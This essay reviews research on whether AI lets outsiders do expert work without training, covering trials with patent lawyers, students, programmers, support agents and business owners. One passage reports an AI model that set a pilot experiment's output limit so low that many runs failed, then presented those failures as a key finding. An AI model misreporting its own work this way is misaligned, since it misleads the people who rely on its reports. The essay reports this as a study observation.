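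Even professionals may add little at some stages of the work. Researchers at New York University and Emory University compared beauty ads made by experts, ads made by experts and then edited by AI, and ads made by AI alone. Fortune (2025) reports that the ads made by AI alone were the most effective and raised the click-through rate by 19 percent in an online trial.

People can still contribute by choosing what to make and refusing to accept a poor version of it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship rather than literature, describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding course on European literature that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched the course, wrote about each of its 35 major works and built a website. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months. He checked the result himself and with other AI systems and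 found no major errors.

But the first version was accurate and dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also confidently interpreted poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, and Fable then fixed it within minutes. People don't need a doctorate to notice that a website is boring, which supports Segato's view that drive and taste go further than they used to. It is harder to notice that an interpretation of a poem ignores Auden's own, and a less careful reader would have published it.

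Mollick also asked for a business that would earn him $20,000 a year, and Fable proposed a service telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects cities were about to fund. He grades business plans for a living, so he could tell that he would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students. An 18-year-old with the same prompt would have received much the same plan but been less able to judge whether to put savings into it.

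### Checking without the training

The strongest objection to the idea that AI replaces training is that people may still need the training to check the AI's work. If recognising a bad statistical analysis takes a statistician's education, then someone who uses AI to produce the analysis still needs that education to check it. A patient with a chatbot's diagnosis and a founder with a chatbot's contract have the same problem.

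In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Readers who had run such experiments would ask why so many answers were missing, but someone without that experience could easily miss the error in a tidy report.

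Using AI doesn't automatically teach people when to doubt it. Wiles and colleagues found that, after their tasks, the consultants who had used ChatGPT were more overconfident about its abilities than the others and worse at guessing which problems it could solve.

How well someone does with AI can depend heavily on knowing which of its answers to reject. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI gets 80 of 100 questions right. An outsider who can't tell good answers from bad ones picks 25 answers at random and replaces them with their own, which are right 5 percent of the time. This removes 20 right answers and 5 wrong ones and adds about one right answer, leaving 61 right. An expert replaces 16 of the 20 wrong answers and only 4 of the 80 right ones. If 60 percent of the expert's replacements are right, the total rises to 88.

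Now suppose a better AI gets 98 right, and both people behave as before. The expert still catches 80 percent of the errors, but there are only two. The expert also still rejects 5 percent of the right answers, which is about five, so these mistaken rejections now outweigh the benefit of catching errors.

| | Accept everything | Outsider's corrections | Expert's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gets 80 of 100 right | 80 | 61 | 88 |
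| AI gets 98 of 100 right | 98 | 75 | 97 |

An outsider who can't judge the AI's answers should accept them all, and the novices Zhang and colleagues studied did roughly that. In the table, the expert adds eight correct answers when the AI is often wrong and none when it is nearly always right. But the table counts all mistakes equally, and a hospital should still pay the expert if the AI's two remaining errors would each kill a patient while the expert's would each waste an afternoon.

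People who doubt the value of degrees can reply that checking work is often much easier than doing it, and that machines can do some of the checking. Mathematics is their best example. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so someone who couldn't follow the argument can still find out that it is correct. They only have to be sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, which is easy for some results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers at most 186 apart, where the previous record was 240. A keen teenager can understand that result without understanding the proof. But it takes years of study to correctly read the statement of a theorem that rests on twenty technical definitions.

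In software, the equivalent is a test, a small program that runs the code and compares the result with the right answer. Tests let people who can't read code check whether it does what they wanted in the cases they thought of. They help much less with problems the outsider has never heard of, such as a login page that an attacker can trick into revealing other customers' data. If the outsider has the AI write the tests too, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests, and the faulty code will pass.

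A second AI model can serve as a critic in fields with no formal checker. The Center for AI Safety's team had one agent do each freelance project while another inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, which improved the results. Fable used similar critics and fact-checkers on the Auden course. They may be why Mollick found so few factual errors, but they didn't point out that the course was boring.

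AI critics are less reliable when deciding whether work is good enough to accept. The same team built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. On newer models, it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.33 percent. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them, but a client who relied on it would have paid for a lot of work that human judges rejected.

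Part of the problem was that the judge had to open and inspect each project in professional software, which AI agents still do poorly. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude, misshapen 3D model. Anyone who opened the model would have seen at once that the two didn't match, but an outsider who had never used 3D software would probably have looked only at the picture.

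Outsiders can also pay for the judgment they lack. An amateur who drafts a contract with AI can have a lawyer review it, which usually takes less time than drafting it. The amateur saves money and the lawyer does less work for each client. But the amateur has to choose a lawyer without being able to judge contracts, and credentials exist to help with that kind of choice.

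## Do people who learn with AI become skilled themselves?

Outsiders who can't yet judge an AI's work might learn to judge it by using the AI. A self-taught programmer could start out accepting whatever code the AI writes and be able to catch its mistakes two years later. Researchers can check whether this happens by letting people work or study with AI for a while and then testing them without it. Wiles and colleagues found that consultants kept no advantage once they lost access to ChatGPT, but the consultants had used it for only about three hours.

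### Patent lawyers after three months

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial with 133 practising patent lawyers at 11 American firms. A patent application describes an invention and contains claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. Lawyers spend years learning to write claims under a senior colleague, partly because one unnecessary "must" or "essential", which they call "patent profanity", can narrow the protection.

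The researchers randomly chose about two thirds of the lawyers to use a writing tool that Google had not yet released. It rewrote passages on request, commented on drafts as an editor or expert reader might, and searched for inconsistencies. For part of the trial, its chat feature ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other lawyers worked without generative AI. After 10 days and again after 90, all the lawyers drafted part of a patent from a fictional inventor's notes. Attorneys from an outside firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. A Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), describes the tests in detail.

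Drafts written with AI were better by 0.34 standard deviations (SD) after 10 days and 0.38 SD after 90. An SD measures the spread of scores, and a gain of 0.4 SD moves an average person to about the 66th percentile. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than more experienced lawyers.

At the end, everyone also had to correct an error-filled, AI-generated draft without using AI, a test close to the job of checking an AI's work. Senior lawyers who had used the tool for three months did 0.45 SD better than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average gain, but in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and Rodchenko report that juniors who had used AI had more strong scores and more weak ones. They suggest that some juniors learned faster with AI while others let it replace the practice they needed.

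In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He thinks only lawyers who already had a sound mental model of the work could use the tool to get better at it. It may also matter that senior lawyers routinely correct other people's drafts, so they were improving at something they already did.

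The result for juniors is weak evidence. Only 24 juniors took the correction test, and only seven of them had worked without AI. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 0.9 SD in either direction, twice the seniors' gain, so juniors may have gained or lost as much as seniors gained. The wider spread of scores also depends on a comparison with those seven people. The seniors' result is firmer because it comes from 67 lawyers, but it is still not precise.

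Of the 133 lawyers, 91 completed the trial. Dropout rates were similar in both groups, so dropout probably didn't distort the comparison much. The trial was smaller than planned. The preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 participants and had them correct flawed drafts in both rounds. A correction test in the first round would have shown how much each junior improved.

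Google ran and funded the study, employs six of the seven authors, and is a client of all 11 firms. These ties are a good reason to be cautious about the size of the drafting gain. They are less of a reason to doubt the result for juniors, because a company promoting a tool has little to gain from reporting that juniors, on average, learned nothing from it. Three months is also too short to show what happens over a career, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*.

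*AI in the patent industry* (Hughes, 2026) reports that patent firms often let only partners and senior associates use AI, and that many partners intend never to give it to trainees, who they think must learn by "hard graft". The trial mostly doesn't support this view, since juniors who used AI wrote better drafts and did no worse on average when they worked without it. But the partners are right to worry about the skill that the correction test measured. According to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former Google and Meta lawyers say that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests. If AI does most of the drafting, firms will need lawyers mainly to review drafts, so today's juniors have to learn to do that.

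### Students and programmers

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in Turkish high schools for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). Some pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, others with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld solutions, and the rest with only their books and notes. Then everyone sat an exam without AI.

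The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48 percent but lowered exam grades by 17 percent compared with pupils who had never had it. The version that gave hints raised practice grades by 127 percent without lowering exam grades. It didn't clearly raise exam grades either, so pupils did about as well on the exam as they would have with books and notes.

In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues had 194 physics students at Harvard take one lesson at home with a GPT-4 tutor and another in a class where they solved problems together with instructors' help. The tutor was designed for the particular lesson and took students through the instructors' worked solutions one step at a time. The median student learned more than twice as much from the tutor as from the class, and in less time. But the students were tested right after each lesson, so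 the study didn't measure how much they remembered later. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial on a mathematics platform in British schools, has the same limitation. Its researchers say that measuring lasting gains would need a longer study in which each student gets one kind of help throughout.

Most people who teach themselves use an ordinary chatbot. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, tested this kind of learning with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. One group could use AI, mainly a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, and the other could not. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations,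 or SD). On a surprise test a week later, its lead was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its new essays, also written without AI, were 0.24 SD better.

Some of the first gain may come from cheating, because more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules on the first test. Excluding the students who admitted it, the gain falls to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later results aren't affected by this.

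*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found the opposite among programmers. In the study, 52 mostly junior software engineers did coding tasks with a Python library that was new to them, half with an AI assistant and half without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference could have been chance. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by the AI company Anthropic. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check AI-written code.

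The assistant in that experiment answered questions in a chat. Newer coding agents write and run whole programs, which leaves the programmer less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that these agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

| People learning | While using AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Senior patent lawyers (Autor and colleagues) | Better drafts | 0.45 SD better at correcting a draft |
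| Junior patent lawyers (Autor and colleagues) | Better drafts, with a larger gain | No average gain, but only 24 people |
| Turkish pupils, ordinary chatbot (Bastani and colleagues) | Practice grades up 48 percent | Exam grades down 17 percent |
| Turkish pupils, hints only (Bastani and colleagues) | Practice grades up 127 percent | No clear change |
| Physics students, designed tutor (Kestin and colleagues) | Shorter lessons | More than twice the gain from a class, tested at once |
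| Undergraduates, ordinary chatbot (Contractor and Reyes) | Essays 0.34 SD better | Test scores 0.21 SD better after a week |
| Programmers, chat assistant (Shen and Tamkin) | No clear time saving | Quiz score of 50 percent against 67 percent |

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29. That is about twice the gain from a typical educational programme tested in a randomised trial, which is about 0.10 SD. But many of the 14 experiments tested tutors with special safeguards, so the average may overstate how much people learn with the chatbots that most of them use.

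Time probably explains part of the disagreement between the experiments. The Middlebury students had 35 minutes and couldn't leave early, so they could use any time AI saved them on writing to read, and they used some of it that way. At home, a student can paste the question, copy the answer and stop.

Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found signs that many students have chatbots solve their math problems. They work for McGraw Hill, which owns the mathematics program ALEKS, and used ten years of its records. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which they can't. After ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 2.8 percent a quarter, or 26.9 percent over eleven quarters. It fell by 31.3 percent among high-school students and didn't change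 among ten-year-olds. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto conclude that students built less lasting knowledge, and weren't just learning more efficiently.

### When using AI teaches something

Learners do best when they keep doing the part of the work that teaches them. According to *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning*, this is because people have to build knowledge for themselves, and AI makes it easy to skip the effort this requires. Contractor and Reyes model a student who puts effort into research and writing. In their model, an AI tutor makes each hour of research more productive, but an AI ghostwriter makes the essay good whether or not the student understands the subject, so the student has less reason to research or write.

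Their chat logs fit this model. Of the students who used AI, 61 percent mostly had it explain things, 9 percent had it do the writing, and most of the others did both. The students who had AI do the writing turned in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, writing on their own, they did slightly worse than the students without AI. These numbers are rough because only about seven students had AI do all the writing.

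Shen and Tamkin found a similar difference among programmers. Those who asked the AI assistant for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or fix the code scored far lower. In both studies people chose how to use AI, and those who ask for explanations may just be more eager to learn.

Experiments that assign people a way of using AI avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners away from just collecting answers, and four of them raised later test scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In another, a tutor with built-in support did no better than ChatGPT. In the last, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. Advice alone may be too weak when students can easily get the full answer.

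Direct answers also seem to help least when someone is badly confused. *When LLM Tutoring Responses Work* (2026) analysed conversations between programming students and an AI. Very confused students came back with the same problem 10.3 percent of the time after getting a direct answer, against 5.3 percent when they didn't get one. Among students who were struggling to keep track of everything, confusion fell in 28.6 percent of cases with hints, against 19.8 percent without. These are correlations, and the AI may have tended to give direct answers to the most stubborn problems.

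Self-taught people can easily adopt the practice of attempting a problem before getting help, which predates chatbots. *DIY productive failure* reports that it improved performance in a large university biology course, even though the comparison group already had active, well-tested teaching. AI makes getting help easier, because learners can ask what was wrong with their attempt. In *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that reviewed students' written mathematical proofs and included a chatbot for questions. In the experiment, which had 148 students, those with the system did better on homework. The least confident students were more likely to use the proof reviewer often, and frequent use was associated with higher final exam scores.

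Learners may also need a foundation for judging what the AI tells them. Autor thinks the junior lawyers lacked one. But the Middlebury students knew almost nothing about gene editing and still gained, so beginners can learn some things from AI. They learned codified knowledge, which a multiple-choice test could measure. Correcting a patent takes judgment about what a court or a competitor might do with its wording, and a beginner may not be able to learn that by reading an AI's suggestions.

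Not every job that depends on practice follows this pattern. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a call centre where an AI assistant helped the least experienced agents most. During outages, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they had it, presumably because they had picked up good replies by reading and sending them hundreds of times. They also find out within minutes whether a reply worked, while a patent lawyer may wait years to see if a claim holds up.

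Yao also describes research on chess, where training with computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. Weaker players gained the most, and those near world-champion level didn't gain. A chess computer takes the opponent's place, so the player still has to choose every move. Contests ban computers, so players regularly find out how well they play without them.

### Free courses and self-taught people

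Before ChatGPT, people already hoped that free knowledge would let determined outsiders manage without a university. Around 2012, Stanford, Harvard and MIT began offering whole courses online, free to anyone. Their best-known student, Battushig Myanganbayar, was a 15-year-old in Mongolia when he took MIT's first online course, on electronic circuits. About 150,000 people signed up, and he was one of 340 who got a perfect score. He then applied to MIT and went there, so the free course helped him most by getting him into a university.

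Most people who signed up for such courses didn't finish. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente's *The MOOC Pivot* (2019) covers six years of massive open online courses (MOOCs) from Harvard and MIT. In 2017–18, about 3 percent of participants completed their course, down from nearly 6 percent three years earlier. About half of those who registered never opened the course materials. Many people sign up only to look around, but in an earlier study of Harvard courses, Reich found that only 22 percent of those who said they intended to finish had done so. Among people who paid for a verified certificate, 46 percent finished in 2017–18. Paying may have kept them going, or they may have been more committed to begin with.

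The courses also mainly reached people who already had credentials. In a 2013 University of Pennsylvania survey of nearly 35,000 people taking its online courses, 83 percent already had a degree. John Hansen and Reich found in 2015 that people from richer, better-educated backgrounds were more likely to enrol in Harvard and MIT courses and, once enrolled, more likely to earn a certificate. Free access to excellent teaching therefore did little to replace degrees, and it may have widened the gap between graduates and everyone else.

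An AI tutor removes one obstacle to learning, which is waiting for help. Someone who got stuck on an online course in 2013 could post on a forum and wait for a reply. Now they can immediately get an explanation suited to what they already know, and ask again if it doesn't help. Studying with AI also seems more enjoyable, which might keep some people going for longer. The Middlebury students who could use it rated their enjoyment 11 percent higher.

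Hopes for AI tutoring often go back to the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that students with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations (SD) higher than students in an ordinary class. Later trials of human tutoring found an average gain of about 0.29 SD, so an AI that matched a typical human tutor would help much less than Bloom's result suggested. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* describes four AI tutors that pharmacy students could use at any hour. Students who used the main one scored higher than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who used it in seven or more sessions scored higher than those who used it once or twice, but the keenest students probably both study more and use the tutor more, so this comparison can't show how much the tutor helped.

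Some people left online courses because they got stuck, but many ran out of time or interest, which was hard to fix. In an experiment reported in 2020, René Kizilcec and colleagues asked some of about a quarter of a million online students to plan when and how they would study. This made them slightly more active in the first weeks but did not raise the share who finished.

In some ways, learning from a chatbot takes more self-discipline than taking an online course, where a professor has chosen and ordered the topics, set deadlines and written an exam. A chatbot will do all that for a learner who asks, but beginners often don't know which topics they are missing. Someone who learns statistics by asking about whatever comes up at work may never hear about a problem that a first-year course covers early on.

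AI also makes it harder for people to notice that they haven't learned a skill. Someone who quits an online programming course in the third week knows they can't program, but with AI they could have a working app by then and believe they had learned how to build one. People are poor judges of how much AI teaches them. When Contractor and Reyes asked those who had studied without AI how much it would have raised their scores, the students guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, more than six times the measured effect.

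Competitive programmers are a good group for studying self-directed learning because they practise for years in their own time on problems they choose. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people solve programming problems and enter rated contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site can't enforce a ban on AI, and Yao couldn't see who used it, so he looked for signs of AI use, such as more problems solved on the first attempt and fewer quick rounds of fixing errors.

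After ChatGPT's release, most users whose practice looked more like this pattern improved more slowly. Practice one standard deviation closer to the pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a reduction equal to 6 percent of the average gain. Users who had reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics showed no clear slowdown. Both are elite competitions that ban AI and supervise their finalists in person. Among collegiate contestants who had started on Codeforces in the AI era, those whose practice shifted further towards the AI pattern tended to score higher in the contest, though the association fell just short of statistical significance.

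Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds let through people who used AI to practise better and kept out those who used it to avoid practising. This fits the experiments, but other explanations also fit the data. Programmers solve more problems on the first attempt as they improve, with or without AI, and contestants on these teams usually have coaches and strong teammates. Most self-taught people have neither, and they don't have to pass a supervised contest. They can still test themselves by regularly solving problems with the AI switched off.

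## Do talented and self-directed people gain more from AI than others?

Yao's results on competitive programmers suggest that talented and self-directed people do gain more from AI, since only the elite contestants showed no clear slowdown. Segato expects a similar pattern. But the first large studies of AI in ordinary jobs found that less skilled workers gained more.

### Weaker workers catch up

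Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents at the call centre whose outages Yao describes, while the company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30 percent. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

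Weaker agents also began to write more like the best ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant learned the habits of the most productive agents and passed them on, which supports Autor's view that AI can learn tacit knowledge from examples.

In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), 453 graduates in jobs such as marketing and grant writing did short writing tasks typical of their work. Those who could use ChatGPT took 40 percent less time, and their work was 18 percent better. People who had written badly without it improved most, while people who had written well kept their high grades and finished sooner.

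In an earlier draft by Noy and Zhang, with 444 participants, 68 percent of those who had ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. On average they spent only three more minutes on the task after pasting in a large block of text, and their work got no better grades than ChatGPT's raw output. The gap between good and bad writers narrowed largely because many of them submitted text that ChatGPT had written.

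A recent analysis of a larger experiment shows that strong workers can also do worse with AI. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report on support agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which randomly chose who could use an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Customers' ratings rose most for agents who had performed poorly before. The top fifth of agents got worse ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. Agents handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well.

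### Stronger business owners pull ahead

Running a business involves fewer questions with a ready answer. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food shops. A random half could ask a GPT-4 adviser about their business over WhatsApp. The others got ordinary business guides, which almost nobody used. The researchers then tracked revenue and profit for two months.

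On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference. But the final version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that the adviser lowered the performance of businesses that had been below the median by nearly 10 percent, and may have raised the performance of those above it by over 15 percent. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for either effect alone.

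Stronger and weaker business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The adviser offered three to five suggestions at a time, and the average owner received nearly two dozen. Weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic advice, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. Stronger owners found suggestions that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

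It is surprising that the AI adviser left weaker owners worse off, because they were free to ignore it. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes 20 suggestions, of which 5 would raise a shop's profit, 5 would lower it by the same amount and 10 would do nothing. An owner who picks at random breaks even on average. Owners lose money on average only if they favor the bad suggestions, perhaps because a discount is easy to understand and quick to try. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, conclude that weaker owners lacked the judgment to filter the advice.

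That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment showed. Past profit depends on location, savings and luck as well as judgment, and a shop with no spare cash may suffer more from a failed discount. After the main results were in, the researchers inferred what owners had done from the text of their survey answers. The division also had little to do with credentials, since the median participant already had a college degree.

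### Coding tools point both ways

Programmers have used AI heavily for longer than most other workers. MIT Sloan reports that when three technology companies introduced an early coding assistant, less experienced developers used it more and benefited more from it. Later studies disagree with one another.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions made from 2019 to 2024 on GitHub, the main code-sharing website. They estimated that an American developer who went from using no AI to using it for 29 percent of their code, the average at the end of 2024, made 3.6 percent more contributions. The entire gain came from experienced developers, whose contributions rose by an estimated 6.2 percent. Newcomers used AI for more of their code (37 percent, against 27 percent for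 the most experienced) but had no detectable gain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, seem to have found that talented and self-directed people gain less from AI than others. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026 and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With AI agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, the least active quarter of developers made 217 percent more commits (the bundles of changes that developers save as they work), and the most active quarter made 62 percent more.

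These percentage gains apply to very different starting points. The least active quarter had averaged 0.4 commits a week, so they added about one. The most active had averaged 20.7, so they added about 13. The gap between the two groups widened in absolute terms, although it narrowed in proportion. The two studies also sorted people differently. Daniotti and colleagues used years on GitHub, while Demirer and colleagues used recent activity, so a veteran who rarely posts code would count as strong in the first study and weak in the second.

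Experience may help more with AI coding agents than with earlier tools. In a study of Cursor users by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, developers with about six and a half more years of work experience accepted 6 percent more of the agent's code, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents*. With autocomplete, which only suggests the next few lines, less experienced people accept more. A high acceptance rate could mean careless checking, but *The productivity impact of coding agents* adds that experienced developers more often plan before asking for code. Schulz wrote that piece for Cursor, which sells the tool.

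Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports the most encouraging results for outsiders. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In sessions that produced code, people in jobs unrelated to software succeeded 29 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for software workers, counting only successes backed by hard evidence such as passing tests.

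Understanding the problem mattered more. An accountant who had never programmed but could state exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow counted as an expert. Novices succeeded in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent of the others. So a working grasp of a subject brought most of the benefit, and mastery added little.

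Anthropic had Claude rate both the user's expertise and the outcome from each transcript, so some of the link between the two may come from Claude's impression of people who write confidently. The company also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards, and weaker users may fall behind at that stage. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, 59 computer science students wrote a program and then had to extend it. When students used agents, differences in their background skill did not show on the first task, but those who understood their code less well found it harder to extend.

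| People studied | What the AI supplied | Who gained more |
|---|---|---|
| Support agents (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Suggested replies | Less skilled agents |
| Alibaba support agents (Ni and colleagues) | Diagnoses and solutions | Weaker agents, while the top fifth got worse |
| Professional writers (Noy and Zhang) | Complete drafts | People who had written worse without it |
| Kenyan business owners (Otis and colleagues) | Many suggestions to choose from | Stronger owners, while weaker ones lost money |
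| GitHub developers, 2019–2024 (Daniotti and colleagues) | Pieces of code | Experienced developers |
| GitHub developers, 2022–2026 (Demirer and colleagues) | Code from agents | The least active in percentage terms, the most active in number of commits |

The rows are fairly consistent if the important difference is how much the user still has to decide. A support agent gets a customer's problem and a ready reply, so most of the job is done. A shop owner has to decide which problems to work on, which advice fits and when to stop. AI narrows the gap in performance between people when it supplies the answer, but it can widen the gap when they have to choose what to pursue. The patent lawyers in the last section also fit this pattern, since juniors gained more than seniors on drafting but not on correcting a draft alone.

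The line between the two kinds of work moves as AI improves. Drafting a press release used to require choices that ChatGPT now makes acceptably by default. For now, though, people still make many choices. In the Claude Code sessions, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. If that division lasts, talented people will gain from knowing what is worth building, and their ability to build it will matter less.

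### Has anyone measured agency?

None of these studies measured self-direction. They sorted people by past output, grades, profits, years of experience or knowledge of the task, and a person can score well on all of those without starting anything unasked. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) comes closer with "AI Interaction Competence", which covers stating a goal clearly, interpreting uncertain output and refining it over several attempts. This skill affected how productive people were with AI, and a little training narrowed the differences without lowering the average. But it is not the same as self-direction, since someone can be good at directing an AI and still wait for a boss to choose the project.

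The experiments also leave little room for agency to matter. Noy and Zhang gave everybody the same sort of task and paid them for doing it well. The Kenyan owners chose their own questions, but even they got regular reminders to use the adviser. By assigning tasks and sending reminders, the experimenters took over the part of the work that Segato thinks will set people apart. A fair test would measure initiative first, give AI to a random half of the participants, leave everyone alone for a year and compare what they had made.

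In 2017, Francisco Campos, Michael Frese and colleagues reported on 1,500 small-business owners in Togo. Some had taken a standard business course, and others a course in personal initiative, which taught them to look for opportunities, plan for obstacles and keep going. The initiative course raised profits by 30 percent. The standard course raised them by 11 percent, which could have been chance. The results support Segato's belief that drive matters, but they weaken his assumption that drive will stay scarce, because they suggest people can learn it. The study predates chatbots, so it can't show whether AI makes initiative more valuable.

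Using a chatbot in one's spare time is voluntary, so records of who uses AI offer some evidence about initiative. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans with a postgraduate degree had tried ChatGPT, compared with 18 percent of those with a high school education or less. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey to official pay records and found that workers who used ChatGPT had already been earning more before it existed, despite having less experience. Both results are from ChatGPT's early years, and its use has spread widely since. Free online courses showed a similar pattern, with people who already had degrees being the keenest users.

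### Ten thousand success stories

Gabriel Petersson left high school in Sweden and became a researcher at OpenAI, where he worked on its video generator, Sora. He says he learned much of the mathematics and machine learning by questioning ChatGPT, though he had also worked for several years as a software engineer at startups. Medvi, a two-person company, is a similar example for founders. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) makes a similar case for employees, based on a one-person software team inside a large company.

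These cases are good evidence that something is possible, but because the failures are missing, they are little evidence of how likely it is. If 10 million people taught themselves a profession with AI and one in 1,000 succeeded, there would be 10,000 success stories. Someone could read one a day for 27 years and never hear about the 9,990,000 people who failed.

The 0.1 percent figure is an average, so talented people's odds could be much higher. If all 10,000 successes came from the ablest 100,000 people, the odds for those people would be 10 percent, and zero for everybody else. But reading about Petersson doesn't help readers find out which group they are in. Success stories also don't show how much AI helped, because they would read much the same whether or not the person would have succeeded without it. If 5,000 of these people would have succeeded anyway, AI doubled the odds, and if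 all 10,000 would have, it made no difference.

### What AI leaves in the way

App stores are more informative than success stories because they also list the apps that failed. Demirer and colleagues counted 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month in Apple's store until early 2025, when coding agents became widely available, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and the share that got fewer than 10 ratings in that period rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

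Each new app's chance of finding even a small audience fell by a third, from 21 to 14 percent, but more newcomers may still succeed. If the number of new apps went from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, the number that reached 10 ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 11,200. More people release apps, but they share roughly the same number of users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or whether people haven't found them yet, and their data leave out software that companies build for themselves.

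Much of the extra work never reaches a store. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180 percent more commits and contributed to 50 percent more projects, but put out only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that other people can install. Demirer and colleagues suggest this is because each stage of making software needs both the previous stage's output and some human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding that it is ready.

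Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs only work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The researchers' estimate is 0.25, which is close to that. With their estimates, the standard formula for the output *Y* of one stage is

*Y* = (0.75 *X*⁻³ + 0.25 *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

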